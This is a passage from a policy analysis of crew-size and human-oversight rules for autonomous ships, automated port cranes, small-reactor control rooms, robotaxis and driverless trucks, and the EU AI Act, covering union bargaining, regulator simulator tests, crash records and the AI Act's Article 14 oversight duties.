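The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which also campaigned against leaving one pilot at the controls, worked on the code's crew rules with several governments. In March 2025 it appeared as a sponsor of a draft proposal with Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and two professional bodies for ships' officers. The draft is attached to the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). It contained no crew numbers. It said that the minimum crew, whether aboard or ashore, must be large enough to handle emergencies and get adequate rest, and it made several more specific demands:

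| Demand in the draft | What happened |
|---|---|
| The master must be aboard whenever anyone else is | The IMO agreed in 2025 |
| One master should not run several ships until governments have studied the idea | The IMO put off the question until after the code's adoption |
| Remote watch officers must have at least a seafarer's qualifications | The code leaves it to each flag state whether to apply the seafarers' standards |

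Nautilus International, a seafarers' union, reported that it had argued strongly throughout for the decision on the master. The unions probably influenced the text, but only governments vote at the IMO, and four of them had sponsored the same proposal, so it is hard to know what the unions could have won alone. The outcome on qualifications was a setback, and it brings back the problem of changing flags, since an owner can look for a flag state that requires less of its remote operators.

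The rule of one master per ship protects jobs as well as safety, and no trial had shown how many ships one master could safely manage. But the unions had to make their case entirely on safety, because the IMO had already decided that the labor and social problems of remote operators belonged to the International Labour Organization. In May 2026, at the session where the committee adopted the code, the Cook Islands asked how the IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the large number of seafarers who might need it, especially those from developing countries.

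### The West Coast agreement of 1960

Dockworkers can bargain over jobs directly, because a shipping company can't register a port in another country the way it can a ship. In 1960 the union on the American West Coast used this power to get money in exchange for giving up its rules on the number of workers.

The contracts and customs of the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), then called the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, slowed cargo handling and fixed the size of work gangs. Some rules limited the weight of each crane load, and others made workers handle the same cargo more than once. On October 18, 1960, the union and the employers' Pacific Maritime Association agreed to remove the rules that interfered with employers' rights over "gang sizes, and manning scales," in the words of ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960).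 Employers could use labor-saving machines and change their methods if they obeyed the safety provisions. A passage quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* describes the employers as "relieved of the use of unnecessary men."

In return, employers paid into a modernization fund, and the existing longshoremen received higher wages, job security and better pensions. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the union's leaders had concluded they could only delay the machines and would eventually lose a showdown. It estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966.

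The agreement was a form of attrition protection. In 1979 Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded that membership had fallen but "no one has been laid off," and that earnings had risen, according to Air Freight News. Fairley was hardly neutral, but he conceded that longshoremen had suffered a temporary setback. Talks over job guarantees and container work broke down in 1971, and the union shut the coast's ports that summer.

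Employers have kept the right to modernize that they bought. A later contract guaranteed union dockworkers a job until retirement, and let employers install more technology and leave clerks' positions empty as clerks retired, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. At one terminal in Long Beach, California, automated trucks and cranes now run without operators. More recently, the union bargained over maintenance staff, and S&P Global reported that a tentative contract specified how many mechanics terminals would need.

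### One operator per crane

The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts. In November 1960, a month after the West Coast agreement, an arbitration board in New York set a charge on containers that workers outside the union had packed or unpacked away from the pier. Employers paid 35 cents a ton on conventional ships, 70 cents on ships partly converted for containers and a dollar on ships converted further. The rate rose with the number of jobs the ship was likely to eliminate. Either side could ask to change the rates if containers affected employment more or less than expected. Dockworkers still receive these "container royalties" as extra income.

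On October 1, 2024, the union began its first coastwide strike since 1977. It lasted three days and ended when employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years. The raise depended on a complete contract, and the two sides still disagreed about automation. Talks broke down in November over semi-automated yard cranes, which stack containers and move partly by themselves. One operator watching a video feed can run several of them. In December President-elect Trump backed the union, writing that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes for American Workers," according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*.

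The dockworkers' union (ILA) and port employers (USMX) reached a deal in January 2025, a week before the union could strike again. Employers got wider rights to install semi-automated cranes, and the union got jobs tied to each machine, according to a source in FreightWaves' *ILA, USMX reach contract agreement on automation, avoiding port strike*. Members ratified the contract in February. The top hourly wage rises from $39 to $63 over the six-year contract (Fortune, 2025), a raise of $48,000 a year for someone working 2,000 hours.

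The contract itself, USMX's *Master Contract*, is more precise than the early reports. (USMX, the United States Maritime Alliance, represents the employers.) It has different rules for different machines:

- **Full automation.** Employers may not use container-handling equipment that is "devoid of human interaction," or build terminals that work that way.
- **Cranes that load ships.** Nobody may operate these remotely.
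- **New yard cranes.** Operators may work remotely, but there must be "a minimum manning of one operator per machine" while a terminal is serving both ships and trucks.
- **New yard cranes serving only ships.** The local union and employers negotiate the number, and both national organizations must approve it.
- **Yard cranes already in use.** They keep their current staffing.

In January, before the contract text was public, Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported that the deal would add one job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in use, and that the new workers in New Jersey would maintain the cranes instead of operating them. The published contract, however, promises an operator, and only for newly installed cranes. Local agreements may provide the maintenance jobs.

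The minimum could be expensive. Labor Notes cited a plan by the Port of Virginia to add 36 semi-automated cranes. A shift would need 36 operators at one per crane, but only nine if each person could run four. At the top wage the contract reaches, the 27 extra operators would cost about $3.4 million a year for each daily shift, before overtime and benefits. The extra cost would be lower if the terminal often served ships and trucks at different times.

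An employer who wants other new technology must first write to the union, describing the technology's effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity, and the number of workers it proposes. The employer cannot buy the equipment at this stage. The local union and the employer have 120 days to agree. If they don't, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute. If it fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The union can delay a machine for seven months or more, but it cannot veto one that the contract allows. An employer who skips the procedure can owe the local container royalty fund $10,000 a day.

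The contract requires employers to describe a machine's effect on safety, but it sets no safety test for the machine or its crew. It also gives no safety reason for having one operator per crane. The only argument, in an appendix, is that skilled operators with cameras and sensors can place containers with gaps as small as two inches. The condition about ships and trucks is related to workload, since a crane is busiest when it serves both. But the number of operators came from a bargain in which employers got more machines and the union got a job on each one.

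### What the power to stop work bought

A dock strike puts pressure on every shipping company that needs the port, whatever flag its ships fly, so the ILA could openly ask for a set number of workers to protect jobs. Seafarers' unions, by contrast, bargain with owners who can change flags and hire from a worldwide labor market, and the rules for autonomous ships come from governments, which unions can't strike against. The unions got a master on board and a delay, but the text of the rules leaves crew size to the flag state.

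Setting staffing levels as a jobs question does less harm in a container yard than it would at sea. Few outsiders enter the yard, and most people at risk from a crane belong to the union or work for the employer. But the size of a tanker's crew affects the safety of coastal residents, fishermen and other ships.

In 1960 the West Coast dock union gave up its rules on gang size in exchange for security for its existing workers, much as SMART-TD's agreement with Union Pacific would protect current train crews after the merger. Employers did not have to refill most of the dockworkers' jobs when they left. The 2025 dock contract instead protects positions, so a retiring crane operator must be replaced. That protection lasts only until the contract expires on September 30, 2030, when employers can offer the union something in return for giving it up.

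## Nuclear control rooms, where tests were used to change the number

The 2025 dock contract set one operator per crane without any test of how many cranes one person could run. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, approved a smaller control room crew because of simulator trials. It allowed three licensed operators to run 12 reactors from one room at plants using a design by NuScale Power, whose small reactors are meant to be installed in groups. The standard federal rule would have required up to 12 people at the controls.

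### A number for each reactor

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

The NRC and the industry concluded from their studies that shift crews had to get better at recognizing and diagnosing trouble. The NRC responded partly by requiring more people. From January 1980 every plant had to have an engineer on duty, called the shift technical advisor, who could help the crew assess an accident. That year the NRC also told plants to keep a senior operator, who is licensed to direct the others, in the control room whenever the reactor was not in cold shutdown. Each site needed at least two senior operators so that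 the shift supervisor could still walk around the plant.

The permanent rule appeared in July 1983 and took effect on January 1, 1984. According to the NRC's *Task HF1*, the agency had planned to work out the right minimum from job analyses, estimates of accident risk and a survey of American and foreign plants. The rule is a table that sets the number of licensed operators by how many reactors and control rooms a site has. One operating reactor needs two senior operators and two operators. Two reactors run from one room need two senior operators and three operators. A separate clause requires a licensed operator at the controls of every reactor that contains fuel.

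Basing crew size on the number of reactors made sense in 1983, because the reactors were large and made similar demands on their crews. This was a less direct response to the accident at Three Mile Island, where the crew had misunderstood what was happening in the plant, because another operator reading the same panel could have made the same mistake.

A plant can also break the rule when it has enough people on shift. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes 22 minutes in October 1993 when the Byron station had no senior operator in its control room, with one reactor at full power. The senior operator had left to look into an equipment problem. The other operators didn't realize he had been the only one in the room until a colleague elsewhere in the plant asked to speak to a senior operator.

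### Twelve reactors in one room

NuScale's reactors, which it calls modules, were to produce 50 megawatts each. Two 1,000-megawatt reactors with five licensed operators produce 400 megawatts per operator. A NuScale plant with one operator per module would produce 50 megawatts per operator, or less if senior operators were counted. With three operators for all 12 modules, it would produce 200 megawatts per operator.

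In September 2015 NuScale proposed six licensed operators for 12 modules. The 1983 table had no entry for more than two reactors in one room, and six people could not sit at 12 sets of controls, so the company needed either an exemption or a new rule for its design. Under guidance the NRC had published in 2005 for its staff reviewing exemption requests, a smaller crew had to protect the public about as well as the existing rule did. This is close to the equivalent level of safety that airlines and railroads must meet. Applicants were expected to show it through a task analysis and tests of the proposed crew.

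NuScale tested the crew of six and reported the results in December 2016. The NRC accepted the results and wrote the six-person crew into its proposed rule certifying the design. Some members of the NRC's advisory committee were still confused about how the six would divide the work. In June 2020 NuScale asked for a crew of three, with no shift technical advisor.

### How the test worked

NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) includes the NRC's evaluation of the request. The company had originally given the technical advisor 32 tasks, most of which duplicated the control room supervisor's oversight work. It dropped the duplicates and gave the rest to other crew members. One senior operator would serve as both shift manager and supervisor. The other two crew members would run the modules, and one of them would also be a senior operator who could check the supervisor's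 decisions.

NuScale then wrote three new scenarios for a simulator of the 12-module control room, and added failures of the automation:

- One module suffered core damage that the crew could do nothing to prevent.
- One module had a serious event during a low-power shutdown while the crew also dealt with trouble on another.
- A single event affected every module at once, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

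The participants had taken part in earlier NuScale trials and received 30 more hours of simulator training. Only three of the 20 events in the scenarios had come up in that training. The company chose participants by location and availability, and said it had ignored their earlier performance.

| Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance, the main criterion | Whether the crew finished each task, and within any time limit | All tasks finished except one, an administrative task with no time limit |
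| Workload | Crew members' own ratings, from 0 to 100, of demands such as effort and frustration | Averages from 10 to 28, depending on the position |
| Situation awareness | How well the crew understood the state of the plant | 90 to 100 percent, with an average of 97 |

The highest workload score, 80, came from a supervisor's rating of frustration. The NRC thought the score reasonable for a scenario that made core damage unavoidable. Its staff watched recordings of the trials in August 2020, sent NuScale 15 questions that October and approved the plan on May 26, 2021.

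In a rehearsal before the main trials, NuScale also had three-person crews run the scenarios that six-person crews had faced in 2016. The smaller crews finished every timed task within its limit, with workload scores similar to those of the larger crews and the same average awareness, 93 percent. Airline pilots asked for a similar comparison in 1981 and never got it. NuScale's comparison did not isolate the effect of crew size, because the smaller crews had more experience with the control room and the company had improved the displays. The company also admitted that the old scenarios were on a corporate drive where a participant could have looked them up, though it saw no sign that anyone had.

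### What the trials could not show

The evaluation mentions two crews. If both ran all three scenarios, there were six trials. Even with no failures in six trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The crews finished their timed tasks with time to spare, which is better evidence than passing alone, but six trials are too few to show that failure is rare.

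The trials also started with all three operators in the room, although the approved plan lets one be anywhere on the site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that operators would have ample time. Its reactors need no human action in any of the accidents the design must withstand. Two actions are important in rarer accidents, and one person can do either from the control room. The NRC staff accepted the answer.

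The case for three operators therefore depends more on the reactor than on the crew. Under the NRC's conditions, the plan applies only if the safety analysis relies on no operator action in those accidents and the few important actions in rarer ones remain simple enough for one person. NuScale was already planning more powerful modules than those in the simulator, and the NRC staff did not know whether the extra power would create new tasks. The plan is among the reports for NuScale's later US460 design, but the NRC noted in its review of that design that the control room work was not yet complete. A plant owner who wants a crew of three must still request an exemption.

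As in airliner certification, the regulator judged only the number the applicant proposed. NuScale showed that six operators were enough and then that three were, but it did not look for the smallest crew that would be enough.

All three scenarios were meant to be busy, yet one position's workload averaged only 10 out of 100. The operators would have even less to do on an ordinary night, and the trials did not measure whether people stay alert through months of quiet shifts. The scenarios also contained only failures the company had thought of.

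### Why a test could settle it

The NRC had written the staffing rule, could grant exemptions from it and judged the evidence. NuScale needed only its regulator's approval, while a railroad that wants one-person crews also needs a new union agreement.

NuScale also had good reason to pay for the trials. Each round-the-clock post takes 4.2 people to staff, so cutting three posts saves about 13 operators. If each operator cost an illustrative $200,000 a year, a plant would save about $2.5 million annually. NuScale already had to build a realistic simulator to develop and check its control room, so the additional trials cost it less than they would have cost a railroad or shipowner without one.

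The company that wrote the scenarios and ran the trials stood to gain from a smaller crew. It added an observer who had not worked on the control room design, and NRC staff checked the recordings, but the NRC had less control than it would have had if it had designed the test itself.

It probably mattered most that no NuScale plant was operating in 2021, so the smaller crew put nobody out of work and no union had members to protect. The 1983 table still applies to existing plants, though their owners may request exemptions. A request to run a plant with fewer people than it employs would be a much harder test of whether simulator evidence can settle staffing levels.

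### New rules without a table

In July 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable," according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency had already adopted Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors under which applicants don't need an exemption for a smaller crew. The rules took effect on April 29, according to the American Action Forum (2026).

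Part 53 has no staffing table. Instead, each applicant submits a staffing plan, which the NRC approves along with the license. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* sets different requirements depending on whether a plant's safety relies on operators taking action. If it does, the applicant must use human factors analysis to show that it has enough operators, which is roughly what NuScale did.

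A "self-reliant" plant is designed to handle accidents without human help. Its staffing plan must provide enough operators to monitor the reactors continually and to have someone responsible at all times. The applicant still has to prove a great deal about the reactor, but the staffing clause for these plants does not require human factors analysis to support the number of operators.

Operators at self-reliant plants do not need individual licenses and do not have to meet the medical requirements for other reactor operators. Their employer trains and examines them under an NRC-approved program and reports their names once a year. In its replies to public comments on the rule, the NRC (2026) estimated that this saves about $2 million per plant.

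The rule allows remote operation but requires that someone be responsible for the plant. One commenter noticed that operators at the first kind of plant might work off site, and that the draft did not guarantee they could stop the reactor from there. The NRC agreed, and now every plant's design must let licensed operators start an immediate shutdown from wherever they work. The agency also told the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, that one operator may hold a license covering comparable reactors at different sites if the same company runs them. The license alone does not allow the operator to run them all at once. The staffing plan would have to justify that.

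Part 57, a proposed rule for microreactors, goes further. The NRC (2026) announced it on April 24, 2026, and said it covers off-site and autonomous operation. Power Magazine reported that it could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors, which would depend on the reactors needing almost no help. The comment period closed on June 15. The rule was evidently not final by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under a 2025 presidential order to speed up licensing.

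No labor union appears on the NRC's list of commenters on Part 53, though 13 submissions were anonymous and many people gave no affiliation. The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority objected to the new class of operators. It wanted them to hold licenses like those of other reactor operators and meet similar medical standards. The NRC answered that these operators would have little effect on safety. That is true if the design works as its analysis predicts, but if the analysis missed something, the operator may be the only person who could notice, and the operator's fitness for the job would then matter.

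The state agency also complained that staffing plans written plant by plant would be hard for states and the public to follow. The NRC replied that the plans would be public and similarly organized. Another commenter wanted every shift to have one manager with authority over the whole plant, but the NRC rejected this as too restrictive.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did keep one requirement that came out of Three Mile Island, in a looser form. Operators must be able to reach someone with engineering expertise if they face a situation their training and procedures do not cover. That person needs a degree in engineering or physical science, or a professional engineer's license, but does not have to be on site. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the agency to drop the degree requirement.

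One member of the public wanted a small panel of experts to handle each new type of reactor until it had run for five to seven years. The NRC replied that early reviews and later inspections could largely address this concern. Seven years at a few plants would be too short to learn much about rare accidents, but long enough to learn how often the automation fails and whether operators with little to do stay alert.

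## Driverless taxis and trucks

Driverless taxis and trucks would replace people who already drive for a living, whereas NuScale's plants had no operators to displace. Union estimates of how many jobs are at risk vary widely. In 2023 the head of the California Labor Federation said that removing truck drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, according to Fortune (2023). When the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, sued over driverless trucks in August 2026, Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gave the figure as 200,000, while Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, gave it as about 400,000.

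Researchers at George Washington University observed commercial robotaxi services, interviewed 27 experts and modeled the costs. In their model, robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent, and the remaining jobs tended to pay more. Salvador (2026) pointed out in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that the result depends on how many vehicles each worker can support.

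### At the wheel, in another seat or at a desk

A company can put a person in one of three places. Someone at the wheel can take over at once. An observer in another seat can help passengers and perhaps stop the car, but usually can't steer. A remote worker responds to requests the car sends over a data link.

Chinese robotaxi companies moved their safety operators from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back, and finally out of the car. Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* follows a worker at Pony.ai who made this move. In 2021 he sat in a test car where he might have to take over five or six times a day. By the end of 2022 the company had approval to test without anyone aboard, and he moved to a desk.

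A person at the wheel is useful only while paying attention, which is hard when the car rarely needs help. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

### What the remote workers control

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls its remote workers assistance agents. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they do not watch the cars continuously. When the software is unsure what to do, it sends an agent a question, and it can reject the answer. Pony.ai works in much the same way. For example, if a traffic officer is turning vehicles away from a closed road, the remote worker looks at the scene and tells the car to take another route, and the car plans the maneuver.

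Some remote workers can move vehicles. Waymo's American team for crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour.

Tesla gave that speed to a Senate inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, published as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies the office questioned refused to reveal how often their remote workers step in. Each also assured the office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators have found a case in which a Waymo car followed wrong information from an agent and passed a school bus whose stop sign was out.

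In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Around half of the agents worked in the Philippines. Goldman Sachs estimated that the industry has about six vehicles per remote worker and could reach 26 by 2035. The two figures may differ mainly in whether they count workers on duty or all employees. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 290 employees, which would give Waymo roughly ten cars per employee.

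Nobody outside the companies can tell whether 43 cars per agent is too many without knowing how often cars ask for help. The ratio also shouldn't be judged on an average day, because cars often need help at the same moment. In September 2025 a hailstorm over Beijing made Pony.ai's cars pull over, and one remote worker spent hours checking vehicles and calling passengers. If a storm stopped every car and each took two minutes to check, an agent with 43 cars would need 86 minutes, while an agent with three would need six.

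China's guidelines for fully driverless taxis allow each remote safety worker to cover no more than three vehicles, Global Times reported. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require other highly automated passenger and freight vehicles to carry a trained person.

Remote staffing preserves few driving jobs at any of these ratios except China's. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles and gave 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. If they averaged 15 miles per hour, the driving took about 267,000 hours a week, enough work for some 6,700 full-time drivers. The 290 remote employees equal about 4 percent of that number. Cleaners, mechanics and field crews make up most of the other jobs in a robotaxi service.

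### The California truck bills

In 2023 the Teamsters sponsored a California bill, AB 316, that would have required a human operator in every driverless truck over 10,000 pounds for at least five years. Highway safety groups supported it, and technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The bill passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, writing that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had enough authority to regulate the trucks.

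The legislature passed a nearly identical bill the next year, and Newsom vetoed that too. He gave more reasons in *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He counted 35 jurisdictions that had authorized testing of heavy driverless vehicles and said California was the only state that actively prohibited them. The DMV was already drafting rules. He also said the bill's backers had turned down several rounds of amendments from his office, and he called the choice between workers and technology a "false binary."

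In his veto messages, Newsom argued that the regulator should decide whether to require a person in the cab. Neither message discussed whether having one prevents crashes.

### What the regulator required

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV finished rules that allow heavy driverless trucks in the state. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it may carry freight commercially. Each stage of testing requires at least 500,000 miles for heavy trucks, ten times the distance for cars. The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

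These rules therefore set a minimum of one person per truck, which ends after 500,000 miles. The arbitrators who gave United's 737s a third pilot set no end point. Ten trucks each covering 100,000 miles a year would together reach 500,000 miles in six months. Even if they had no crashes in that distance, their true crash rate could be as high as one every 167,000 miles, at the 95 percent confidence level. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites research showing that vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles or more to show how safe they are in terms of deaths and injuries.

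The final rules are also looser than the draft Newsom cited in his veto. That draft would have limited heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour. The final version allows them on slower roads, but on local roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, they may run only on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that it dropped a requirement to list every route because companies objected to the burden.

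The DMV made a similar change for remote staff. It had proposed requiring special permits for both remote drivers, who steer and brake, and remote assistants, who only advise. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had supported requiring permits for both. The final rule requires them only for remote drivers, while assistants need training and a valid driver's license.

The rules also require companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. This indirectly limits the supervision ratio, since a company with too few people would miss the deadline. The deadline doesn't apply to requests for help sent by the cars.

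City buses keep their drivers because the rules still bar heavy driverless vehicles from carrying passengers, except for small buses run by or with public bodies and universities.

Teamsters California sued the DMV on August 5, 2026, accusing it of bypassing state law (Teamsters California, 2026). The union's announcement stressed danger to the public, while much of the news coverage led with jobs. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with approval to test heavy trucks that month. Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027 and could change the rules again.

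### Fights in other states and cities

| Place | Proposal | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | A study, then a human safety operator in every driverless car | Council members put off a vote in October 2025 |
| New York State | Permission for robotaxis outside New York City | Governor withdrew it in February 2026, for lack of support |
| Massachusetts | Permission for driverless ride services | Governor dropped it in spring 2026 |
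| Minneapolis | A paid safety monitor in every robotaxi | Mayor vetoed it, and an override failed in October 2026 |
| St. Paul | A study of driverless vehicles | Council approved it in October 2026 |

The Boston plan would give the Teamsters, the App Drivers Union and two other labor organizations seats on an advisory board that would recommend whether the cars should run in the city at all, according to Reason (2025). A Waymo spokesman said this would make Boston the first major city to ban the cars "based entirely on vibes," The Daily Upside's *Boston Wages War on Waymo* reported.

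Minneapolis came closest to setting a staffing minimum. Its ordinance would have required a monitor with a driver's license, paid at least the minimum wage, starting in October 2027, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Supporters openly argued that thousands of rideshare drivers could otherwise lose their work. Mayor Jacob Frey's office called the measure "a back door ban" and warned that it would provoke the state into overruling the city. Frey vetoed it, and the council voted 7 to 5 to override him, two votes short of the nine it needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* (2026). The ordinance's backers plan to try again.

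The mayor was right about the cost. Based on Waymo's February figures, a monitor in every car would add about $10.70 to each ride at an illustrative $16 an hour. The 70 remote posts would cost about 75 cents a ride, even at $25 an hour.

In Massachusetts, union leaders met the state's economic development secretary, and the governor's office then removed permission for driverless cars from a business bill (Boston Globe, cited in Wilkins (2026), *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Unions continued their campaign in Cambridge, where they testified before a council committee in October (Petersen (2026), *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

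So far, whichever side needed a new law has lost or stalled. Unions have not won laws requiring human operators in California or Minneapolis, and companies have not won laws allowing robotaxis in Massachusetts or New York. California opened its roads to driverless trucks only because an agency could do it without the legislature.

### Federal override

Congress could end these fights by overriding state laws. The SELF DRIVE Act, which was before Congress in May 2026, would stop states from restricting an automated driving system in interstate commerce once its manufacturer has written a safety case. A state law requiring a person aboard would probably count as such a restriction, although courts would have to decide. The Federal Railroad Administration tried to override state laws on train crews in 2019, but a court struck down the attempt.

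In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under closer oversight. The vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so an operator aboard could do little more than press a stop button. A law like Boston's would therefore have to specify what "able to intervene" means.

### What the crash records show

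Waymo has by far the largest record of driverless driving in the United States. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo estimates the human rate largely from police records in the places where it operates, adjusted for unreported crashes.

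Waymo chose the method and did the calculations, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A careful professional in a new taxi would be harder to beat. But Waymo would have to be overstating the human crash rate more than fivefold for the advantage to disappear, so its cars are very probably involved in fewer injuries than ordinary drivers on the same streets. The comparison is less certain for deaths. At the national rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

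Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not show a legislature what a monitor adds, because the analysis has no group of driverless cars with monitors. The record also comes from cars supported by remote agents, so the same results can't be assumed if a company keeps the software but doubles the number of cars per agent.

By a rough calculation, monitors would be an expensive way to prevent injuries. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would have about 0.7, or around three a week at February's mileage. Monitors at $16 an hour would cost about $4.3 million a week. That is about $1.5 million per crash prevented if they prevented every one, and about $6 million if they prevented a quarter. Most injury crashes cause minor injuries.

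The freeway failures are the best evidence for having someone aboard. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops reported at the end of November that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. An alert person at the wheel would probably have stopped at the closure. California responded by limiting where the cars could go, and they continued to run on city streets.

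Driverless trucks have no record as large as Waymo's. Waymo's record does not transfer to them, because a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, takes much longer to stop and spends most of its time on highways, from which California had just removed Waymo. An operator would also be better value in a truck, because an hour's wage covers about four times as many miles at highway speed as in a city taxi, and each crash prevented would usually have done more damage.

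### Why the unions went to lawmakers

Pilots, train crews and dockworkers already worked for the companies that wanted to cut their jobs, so they could negotiate staffing levels into their contracts and strike to keep them. Waymo and the driverless truck companies are new and largely without unions. A strike by taxi or truck drivers would not stop the driverless vehicles, and might bring those companies more customers.

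The Teamsters have contracts with conventional carriers such as UPS and could bargain for a driver in every truck. Each contract would bind only one employer, which would then compete with companies that had no driver to pay. A contract won by the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts, would likewise not bind Waymo, because the union's members drive for Uber and Lyft. A state law would cover every company.

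Buyouts settled many of the older disputes, but there is nobody to make that trade when a law requires monitors. A robotaxi company would save about $10.70 a ride by avoiding monitors, but it can't buy out drivers who work for someone else.

Lawmakers could make the trade for them by putting a charge on each driverless ride, much like New York's 1960 charge on containers. At Waymo's February ride volume, a 50-cent charge would raise about $10 million a year, or roughly $1,600 for each of the 6,700 drivers its cars could replace. A $5 charge would raise about $15,600 per driver and still cost the company less than half as much as the monitors.

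## Human oversight of AI in law, contracts and company practice

The Minneapolis ordinance would have required one monitor in every robotaxi. Most rules on human oversight of AI set no such ratio. They require that a person be able to overrule the system, or that a member of a particular profession make the decision, and the employer works out how many people that takes.

### The European Union's AI Act

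The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions, policing and critical infrastructure, or built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current rule on human oversight. Whoever builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, and the overseers must be able to:

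- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Like the FAA's ten workload factors, the list has no scores or passing mark. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. An employer could assign one recruiter to check five or 500 AI rankings of job applicants a day.

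The EU AI Act leaves the staffing of human oversight to the employer. The European Commission (2021) proposed letting organizations that use a system decide how to organize their own resources for oversight, and the final Act kept this freedom. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, but the Act does not require it to negotiate staffing with them.

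Governments also lowered the standard for overseers. The 2021 proposal expected them to "fully understand" a system. Spain objected that this could be impossible, and the final text uses "properly understand" instead. Spain was right about modern AI, which even its developers cannot fully explain, but the change leaves more room to argue about whether an overseer is competent.

### Two people for a biometric match

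The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people from a distance by comparing a face or another physical trait with a database. At least two people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The two-person requirement was already in the Commission's first proposal. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies it by the serious consequences of a wrong match. Those consequences are a reason to check carefully, but they do not explain why one person would be too few or two enough. Officials called the requirement the "four eyes" rule, after the practice in banking and elsewhere of having two people approve a risky action.

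Governments disagreed in 2021 about how many people should verify a biometric match. Portugal wanted two people to judge the match independently rather than look at the same screen side by side. France thought two people excessive and proposed one. Spain proposed one qualified person, arguing that border agencies used biometric checks so often that double verification would require an unreasonable number of trained staff.

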